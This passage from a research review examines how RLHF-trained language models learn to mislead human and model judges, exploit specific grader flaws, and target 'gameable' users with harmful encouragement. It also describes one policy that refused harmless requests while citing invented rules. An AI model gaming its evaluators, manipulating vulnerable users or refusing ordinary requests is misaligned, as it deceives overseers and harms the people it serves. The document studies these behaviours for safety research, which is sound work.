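| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' answers as on answers from before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

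The errors fooled people as well as the automatic reward, so they were not confined to one fitted model. Only one group judged each task, so the experiment can't show whether the errors exploited a weakness specific to that group. The time limit was probably part of the weakness. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people with no time limit, and the apparent gain vanished when those answers replaced the judgments of time-limited readers.

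The experiment measured convincing wrong answers, not agreement with a user. No prompt contained a user's belief, and the evaluators judged correctness without saying which answer they liked. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports the related result that RLHF increased both misleading language and evaluators' satisfaction, but it did not test whether the effect carried over to new evaluators.

### A dispute over the question-answering result

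In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code behind the experiment and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The models' input was only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. The policy received a passage cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When the researchers ran the original code themselves, the trained policy almost always chose the same letter.

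They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passage for both models, a newer policy model and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as the reward rose, so the choice of policy model also affected the original result.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, the other reading setup or the programming experiment, but they found that about 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short. They report that the original researchers defended the missing information as part of a realistic setup. The human evaluation is still evidence that people accepted more of these models' wrong answers after training, but the critique casts doubt on whether ordinary training would have produced such models.

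Neither reward model could see the passage, which also affects how to interpret the similarity between the two reading setups. Their false positive rates rose by 24.1 and 23.5 points, although the ratings came from different people. This could reflect a weakness common to both populations, but the missing passage alone could have led both policies to favor persuasion over accuracy. Similarly, if a sycophancy experiment bars two rater populations from looking anything up, a weakness they share may come from that rule rather than from the raters themselves.

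### Wrong answers that fool several judges

Experiments in 2026 mostly used language models as judges, which makes it easy to score the same answers many times. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer grade-school math problems with its reasoning suppressed, then judge its own answers without an answer key. Zhou then trained the model on those verdicts with DPO. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Acceptance didn't rise significantly when the reward was exact correctness instead of the judge's verdict, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

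Other judges then scored the same answers. The table shows false positive rates for the run with the mildest effects. The last column gives each judge's increase as a share of the largest increase possible. For example, a judge that went from accepting 60% of wrong answers to 80% rose by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points, or half.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Rise (points) | Share of possible rise |
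|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (gave the training verdicts) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 11.4 | 20% |

The rises in points suggest that errors spread more easily within the Qwen family. The last column shows a different pattern, because Gemma accepted so many wrong answers at the start that it had little room to rise. Only Llama was resistant by both measures. Zhou did not train policies against each of these judges and test every policy on every judge, so these numbers can't show the full interaction between training judge and test judge.

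Zhou explains the transfer by a signal that all the judges respond to, which is how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge's false positive rate is then 50%. Because the judges tend to fail on the same answers, all three accept the same wrong answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% if their errors were unrelated. The overlap was smaller in the math experiment, where all three judges accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 if their errors had been unrelated. Most of the panel's failures therefore came from each judge being lenient on its own.

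Requiring all three judges to accept an answer during training did not solve the problem. The panel's false positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Training against several judges rewards the policy for exploiting errors that they share, so its mistakes may transfer better to a new judge.

Changing the procedure helped much more than changing the judge. The 4-billion-parameter judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute each answer before judging it. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging. The apparent weakness of many judges came largely from judging an answer without first solving the problem. Sycophancy experiments could similarly have raters answer the question before they see the user's belief or the reply.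 This should help only raters who know the answer or can find it. On programming problems, the same procedure made Zhou's smallest judge slightly worse because most of its own solutions were wrong.

The effects of training can also vary between runs. With a Gemma policy, judges became easier to fool in three of five runs. In a crossed experiment with one run per population, this variation could look like an interaction.

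### Uneven transfer from weak and strong judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies by reinforcement learning against eight judges, in 12 combinations. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any combination, while acceptance rose in all 11 where Wang recorded it. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for instance, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

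Training on correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge's reward explains why that policy had failed to improve. The smaller policy did not detectably improve even with correct rewards, so its lack of improvement is weaker evidence that the judges' rewards were at fault.

Wang then had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model score wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge changed Llama's scores by 5% of the possible rise for one policy and −18% for the other. Answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges produced between 7% and 36% of the possible rise, though some of these were correct answers that the scoring program misread. Llama's 17% in Zhou's experiment falls within that range.

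The reason for this difference is unclear. Weak judges might accept crude errors that others notice, but when a language model sorted samples of the errors by type, arithmetic slips were no more common under the weakest judge than under the stronger ones. Still, a failure to transfer may occur because the training judge was very weak, so an experimenter who compares two rater populations should first check that both are about equally good at spotting wrong replies.

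Wang crossed the policies with the judges during training but used only one outside judge afterward. Having every judge score every policy's answers would complete the crossed design without further training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also found that a policy trained against a weaker, fixed judge quickly learned to exploit that judge.

### When the gold judge is also a model

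Where no answer key exists, experimenters often use a stronger model as the gold standard. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both graders' scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

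Yang and colleagues do not treat Claude's grades as the truth. Because one judge may simply be stricter, they rely on the growth of the gap between the two judges' scores, not its size. Subtracting the same amount from every answer can't make one curve fall while the other rises, but a bias against a particular feature can. If Claude graded bulleted summaries lower and training made them more common, its grades would fall even if quality stayed the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gold judge's errors could change with the policy. They also checked the answers for signs of exploitation and found them increasingly uniform and template-like.

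A gold judge can also be too generous. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned from its grades of replies to general requests. Some gave a score directly, while others reasoned in writing first. Policies trained against the direct judges showed the familiar pattern of nearly perfect scores from the training judge and falling scores from the gold judge.

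Policies trained against the reasoning judges also kept scoring higher with the gold judge, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read one such policy's replies and found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule against them and add a note approving its own refusal. More than 100 replies they inspected followed this pattern, though by score alone the policy would count as really improved. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against the pattern, but the judge still failed to catch it.

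The same policy also fooled GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, where it beat an older Gemini model in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. Since OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the gold judge, they may share weaknesses that another developer's model would lack. Policies built from two other starting models scored lower on the benchmark, so the outcome also depends on which exploits a policy can discover.

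The reasoning judges had learned by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning, but Liu and colleagues also trained some without that step. At the smaller size, these agreed with the gold judge almost as well on ordinary replies, scoring 85.1 instead of 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Yet policies trained against them improved only on the training judge's scores. So two evaluators can agree about equally well with a third on ordinary replies and still differ in which of its weaknesses they share. An experimenter therefore can't choose an independent evaluator just by measuring agreement before training.

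For sycophancy, the last step should use questions with known answers or careful human checks of the replies, even if this means using fewer prompts.

### Applying the design to sycophancy

Apparently no one has studied sycophancy by training policies on one rater population and having another score them. The closest work is a small experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), in which a user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem and the model says whether it is right. Calling a wrong answer right earns a reward of $s$, which represents how suggestible the evaluator is, and calling it wrong earns 1. Endorsing the mistake therefore earns more than correcting it at $s=1.2$ and less at $s=0.6$.

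The model received a label describing the evaluator's suggestibility, $s$. Training covered only values of $s$ from 0.5 up, and the test used a label for an evaluator with no suggestibility. Models trained with accurate labels followed them better than models trained with shuffled labels, and did best under the new label. But the evaluators were formulas, and the experiment changed the label given to the model rather than having a new evaluator score finished replies.

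A direct test on sycophancy should report how often each policy endorses false beliefs as well as how often each population of raters accepts those endorsements. The math experiments did not need the first measurement. Suppose a starting model endorses 30% of false beliefs and raters accept half of those endorsements. After training, the model endorses 60% and raters still accept half. Sycophancy has doubled, yet the false positive rate is still 50%, because the policy flatters more often but no more convincingly.

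The raters should also say, separately, whether each reply is correct and whether they prefer it to a correction of similar length by the same model. Their answers would show whether they missed the error or noticed it and liked the support anyway.

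## Testing whether behavior follows one evaluator's weaknesses

Scoring finished replies with new evaluators can show that a policy fools its own evaluator more than others, but not how it came to do so. Four further tests address that question. From least to most informative, an experimenter can change what the evaluator prefers, predict which of the evaluator's flaws the policy will exploit, vary what the policy can see about the evaluator, or tell the policy about a flaw that training never rewarded it for exploiting. A policy that only repeats what earned reward could give a positive result on every test except the last.

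### Changing what the judge prefers

The simplest test is to train copies of one model under judges biased toward or against agreement, then check whether the copies' sycophancy differs accordingly. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta, did this with written rubrics. For each of 20 values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, it paired a rubric that emphasized the value with one that favored its opposite. The same language model, gpt-oss-120b, was the judge throughout, so only the rubric differed.

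They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately under each of the 40 rubrics, and once under a neutral judge. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several replies to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They then sent each model about 3,300 test messages and measured inappropriate agreement, which is how often the model failed to challenge a claim when it should have.

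After 1,000 training steps, the rate averaged 39.88% under the rubrics that emphasized a value, 37.89% under the neutral judge, and 36.93% under the opposite rubrics. The 2.95-point gap between the opposing rubrics is small, but it went the same way in all 20 pairs. If the rubrics made no difference and the pairs were independent, all 20 would agree about once in 500,000 tries. The gap was 1.07 points at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, so it grew by about a quarter of a point per 100 steps and had not leveled off by step 1,000.

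These values were atypical because the researchers had screened 3,602 values for ones likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. Some of the resulting rubrics rewarded it almost explicitly. The rubric for social harmony favored replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the gap varied in direction. Emphasizing self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing clinical precision reduced it. The experiment shows that a judge's leaning can cause sycophancy, but not how often ordinary rubrics cause it.

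The result gives modest support to the weak reading of "adversarial", in which training selects replies because they trigger an evaluator's errors. Ordinary rater bias explains the result at least as well, since a judge that follows a rubric favoring agreement will reward agreement everywhere. To distinguish these explanations, the rubrics would have to make different judges tolerate falsehoods on different topics.

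### Predicting the flaw before training

In a stricter test, researchers predict before training which flaw the policy will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) did this with math problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy answered the problems, and a language model judged each answer against the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no math. The paper studied 14 types of these answers, including stray symbols, openings with no argument after them, and bare claims that the answer is correct.

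A pattern can earn reward only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Let $p$ be the chance that the starting policy produces a pattern, $F$ the judge's false positive rate for it, and $N$ the number of responses per training step. The expected number of rewarded responses per step is the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\,p\,F.$$

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of 5.1. One that the policy produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The policy should therefore exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge accepts the other at a higher rate.

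Without intervention, this small policy produced the patterns in only 19 of about 175,000 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore introduced them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They divided the patterns into three groups and rotated the doses in a Latin square, so that each group received each dose once. The table shows the share of the fine-tuning examples that went to each pattern in a group.

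| Starting policy | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The rotation separates a judge's false positive rate for a pattern, which stays the same across the three policies, from the policy's tendency to produce that pattern, which changes. If the false positive rate alone decided the outcome, the same pattern would win against a given judge with all three policies.

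The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and the policy came to exploit a pattern in 12 of them. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, had the highest false positive rate in six, and was the one the starting policy produced most often in two. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted two patterns, one that the policy produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. The policy first exploited the pattern with higher exposure in all six. In four other runs, they banned one pattern by rule. Exposure correctly predicted the exploited pattern in three of these runs, and the false positive rate did so in none.

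The behavior also depended on the judge when the starting policy was the same. One judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the model its developers built it from accepted them on 13% and 37%. Policies exploited the more lenient judge in all three runs on hard problems and the other judge in one. The more lenient judge was also more accurate on ordinary answers, so an accuracy test would have favored the judge that policies exploited more often.

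Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight responses of which the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted response receives an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

A response gets an advantage of 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but 0.5 if the judge accepts six. A pattern that the judge wrongly accepts therefore gets the largest advantage where the policy seldom earns reward by answering correctly.

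These results strongly support the weak reading. The calculation uses two frequencies and requires no assumptions about what the policy knows about the judge. Some of the patterns look like deliberate manipulation because they address the grader or claim authority for the answer. But the policy had learned them from planted examples, and training made the successful ones more common, so reading such a reply can't show that the policy understood its judge.

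The best non-adversarial explanation is extremal Goodhart. Judges fail on strange outputs, and the researchers had taught the policy to produce some. That probably explains why the judges had these flaws, but not why policies with the same starting weights fared differently under different judges, or why the product of the two frequencies predicted the winner. The evidence is also limited to one small policy, a few hundred training steps and patterns that rarely arise naturally at this scale.

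Exposure predicts only which pattern wins first. In several runs, a pattern with a higher false positive rate later replaced it. Once one pattern makes up most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's own, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can still become more common. Experimenters should therefore repeat the measurements during training.

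### The same audit for sycophancy

Nobody appears to have run this audit on sycophancy. The experimenter would sort false beliefs by topic, then measure how often the starting policy endorses each kind and how often the evaluator accepts the endorsement. But exposure alone can mislead here because a correction can also earn reward. Lyu and colleagues account for this with a second score, which replaces $F$ with $F-q$ and divides by $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is now the judge's average acceptance rate for the starting policy's responses. Both scores gave the same winners in the 12 main runs and the six two-pattern runs.

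Suppose the policy endorses a false belief with probability $p$, and the evaluator accepts endorsements at rate $F$ and corrections at rate $C$. Then $q=pF+(1-p)C$, and the numerator of the second score becomes

$$p(F-q)=p(1-p)(F-C).$$

This is the rule Shapira and colleagues derived for weak optimization, with the reward gap $\Delta$ equal to $F-C$ and the KL penalty set to 1. The table applies both measures to three invented topics.

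| Topic of the false belief | Policy endorses | Evaluator accepts endorsements | Evaluator accepts corrections | Rewarded endorsements per 100 replies | $p(1-p)(F-C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 50% | 60% | 50% | 30 | +0.025 |
| Dates | 40% | 50% | 90% | 20 | −0.096 |
| Medicine | 20% | 90% | 50% | 18 | +0.064 |

Medicine ranks last by number of rewarded endorsements, but training pushes hardest toward false medical endorsements because the evaluator strongly prefers them to corrections. Agreement with false dates should fall, although many replies that agree with them earn reward at first.

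Testing the weak reading requires two evaluators with different weaknesses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) provides candidates by taking cases where a reward model scored the right answer higher and measuring how often it switches to a wrong answer when the user suggests one. The table compares two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama.

| Question set | Qwen-based model switches | Llama-based model switches |
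|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 25.2% | 51.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.9% | 23.9% |
| PlausibleQA (facts with plausible wrong answers) | 19.5% | 11.7% |
| BIG-Bench (mixed tasks) | 36.5% | 30.5% |

The Llama-based model is much weaker on math, and the Qwen-based model is weaker on PlausibleQA. If an experimenter trains one copy of a policy against each model, the copy trained against the Llama-based model should become relatively more sycophantic about math, and the other about PlausibleQA facts. A habit learned on one topic may spread to others, so early checkpoints would give the clearest result. The rates behind this comparison come from short answers, so the experimenter would first have to repeat the measurements on the policy's own full replies.

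Changing one weakness in a single evaluator would be even cleaner. *One Bias After Another* tried this by finding a direction in each reward model's activations that separates agreement from disagreement, and removing it. For the Qwen-based model, the switching rate on BIG-Bench fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. For a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, the same method lowered the rate on MMLU from 50.0% to 36.2% but raised it on math from 75.6% to 88.7%. Experimenters who use this method therefore need to measure the edited evaluator again on every topic.

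### Varying cues about the evaluator

So far, the policy has had no way to tell evaluators apart, but it often can when users rate replies to their own messages. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model does with cues about who is rating it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on ratings from simulated users, using the best-rated and worst-rated conversations from each round as examples of what to do and what to avoid.

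In the most relevant setting, the model played a therapist for users tempted by smoking, gambling, theft or other harmful behavior. Some users, whom the paper calls gameable, gave high ratings when the model encouraged the behavior. The rest rewarded sound advice. Notes at the start of each conversation portrayed gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

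To illustrate the effect, Williams and colleagues gave the trained model two conversations that differed only in the user's character traits. The model encouraged the gameable user and advised the other one properly. The problem, the request and the model's weights were the same, so the traits must account for the difference. This comparison is much more informative than comparing average replies to the two groups, because the groups' messages may differ in many ways.

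A model might react differently to the word "gullible" for reasons unrelated to training, so the researchers also changed the cue. In these experiments, half the users were gameable.

- When the only cue was a fondness for red or for blue, the model learned the harmful behavior faster than it had with traits such as gullibility.
- When the cues in the user's message were subtle, the model struggled to tell users apart in one turn but had no trouble with two.
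- When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, the model had to rely on how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

The result with colors suggests the best non-adversarial explanation, which is that the model learned a habit tied to a cue. Liking red doesn't make anyone easier to fool, but the model could still learn that encouragement earns high ratings when red appears in the notes, just as it might learn to write more simply for children. The model did use information about its evaluator, which fits the wording of the strong reading. But the habit is enough to explain the behavior, so the experiment supports the weak reading more firmly.

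The model's written reasoning does not settle the matter, because it may not reflect how the model chose its reply. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to manipulate users for their supposed benefit.

The simulation also made it easy to recognize the minority. Let $g$ be the share of gameable users, and suppose that encouragement gains as much rating from a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. After seeing a cue, encouragement pays on average only if

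$$\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{gameable})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{other})}>\frac{1-g}{g}.$$

If half the users are gameable, any cue that is more common among them is enough. If 2% are, the cue must be at least 49 times as common among them as among other users. The notes in the simulation met this standard because the researchers wrote different traits for the two groups. Real users give noisier signals, although a chatbot that remembers many conversations could combine several of them.

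Language models played all the users, and their instructions determined which users would reward harmful encouragement. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. It also applies less directly to paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its reply. Raters who hold the conversations themselves, as some did for HH-RLHF, are an exception.

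Standard sycophancy tests mostly missed the behavior. Williams and colleagues ran two tests designed by Sharma and colleagues, one with quiz questions and one with feedback on a user's work. The model scored about the same before and after training with 2% gameable users. Neither test includes the cue, which is a note that portrays the user as gullible. Even if a test included such users at their natural frequency, the overall rate of harmful replies would rise by at most 2 points.

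A missing cue can't be the whole reason, because scores often barely moved even when every user was gameable. Encouraging someone to gamble is different from agreeing with a wrong quiz answer, and a model can learn one without the other. Mixing ordinary safety data into training made the results even more misleading, because test scores improved while the harmful behavior toward gameable users remained. An experimenter testing for targeted sycophancy should therefore use matched pairs of users and the same kinds of request that appeared in training.

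### Flaws that training never rewarded

An experimenter can rule out a habit tied to a cue by telling the model about a flaw that played no part in its training rewards. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a model designed to respond to such information. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 synthetic documents about a fictional study of reward models.

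The documents described 52 flaws in the fictional world's reward models. For example, these reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor, although users share neither preference. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws, first with demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. They held out the other five. The model had been trained on documents describing these flaws, but the later training was not meant to reward it for exploiting them. The table shows how often the model exploited a held-out flaw when it had the opportunity.

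| Stage | Held-out flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17% |
| After the documents | 20% |
| After demonstrations | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% |

Repeating the training without the documents raised the rate only from 17% to 20%. Learning to exploit the 47 flaws was therefore not enough to make the model exploit the other five. It also needed the information that reward models favored those behaviors.

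A few training examples contained held-out behaviors by mistake, and the documents may have made the model quicker to learn from them. Marks and colleagues trained another version without any demonstrations, and it still exploited the held-out flaws more often after reinforcement learning. This makes leakage a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a reply that exploited both a rewarded flaw and a held-out one could earn reward.

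Marks and colleagues also used prompts to describe new reward-model flaws. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models like some feature, such as blocks of code, and then answered a question about a different article. Control prompts attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. A model that had only become more suggestible would use the feature in every case. Before the training to exploit flaws, the model responded to preferences attributed to reward models almost the same way as to those attributed to the other groups. The difference grew during that training, but it also grew somewhat in the version that had never read the documents, and the researchers could not explain why.

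The researchers set out to produce this behavior, and even generated the demonstrations by instructing a model to maximize its reward-model score. The trained model is therefore best treated as a positive control, a case in which a working test should give a positive result. The test's success supports the strong reading for this model, but it is not evidence that ordinary training on ratings produces such models. Most of the flaws also have little to do with sycophancy. Of the five held-out flaws, the closest was complimenting the user in Chinese, and none involved a false belief.

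A replication suggests that even a positive control can be hard to detect. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, used the same documents with the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The model exploited held-out flaws more often after DPO, but less often than before after training only to imitate high-scoring replies. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that some of those replies had passed up chances to exploit a held-out flaw, so the model learned to do the same. When the prompt described new flaws, the difference between reward models and other entities was small, with largely overlapping confidence intervals, compared with a rise of 11 points for the Anthropic model. A negative result on that test would be weak evidence that a model ignores its evaluator.

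*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies the idea to training that was not designed to create the behavior. It uses synthetic documents to change what a model believes its grader rewards, so that the grader's preferences conflict with those of users or developers. The experiment tested checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On coding and alignment tasks, the checkpoints often followed the grader's preferences, and they generally did so more as training continued. The method also worked on a positive control, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit its rewards. Its average shift toward the grader's preference was 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

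The o3 result is the best evidence here for the strong reading in a model that wasn't built to show it. A harmless explanation is that models treat a grader's preferences as guidance on what makes a good answer, as students do with a marking scheme. This is less likely because those preferences conflict with what users or developers want, though a model may still assume that the grader has the final say. The tasks did not measure agreement with mistaken users, so a new experiment is needed to test whether the result applies to sycophancy.

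That experiment could give copies of a policy different documents about what graders can check. One copy's documents would state that graders can't verify dates, and another's that they can't verify arithmetic. Neither weakness should have affected the policy's earlier rewards, and both sets of documents should state that users want to be corrected. A control copy's documents would state that some other group, such as tour guides, can't verify dates. The table gives the predictions for false dates.

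| Who can't verify dates, according to the documents | Learned habit of agreement | General suggestibility | Use of information about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders | No change | Endorses more false dates | Endorses more false dates |
| Tour guides | No change | Endorses more false dates | No change |

The copy given the documents about arithmetic shows whether the change is specific to the described weakness. If the strong reading is right, this copy should endorse more false sums but not more false dates. If it endorses more of both, the documents may have made the policy more likely to endorse false claims in general.

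Before interpreting a lack of change in behavior, the experimenter should check that the policy believes the documents. Marks and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions about their fictional study. The documents raised the model's probability for the correct answer from 42% to 90%.
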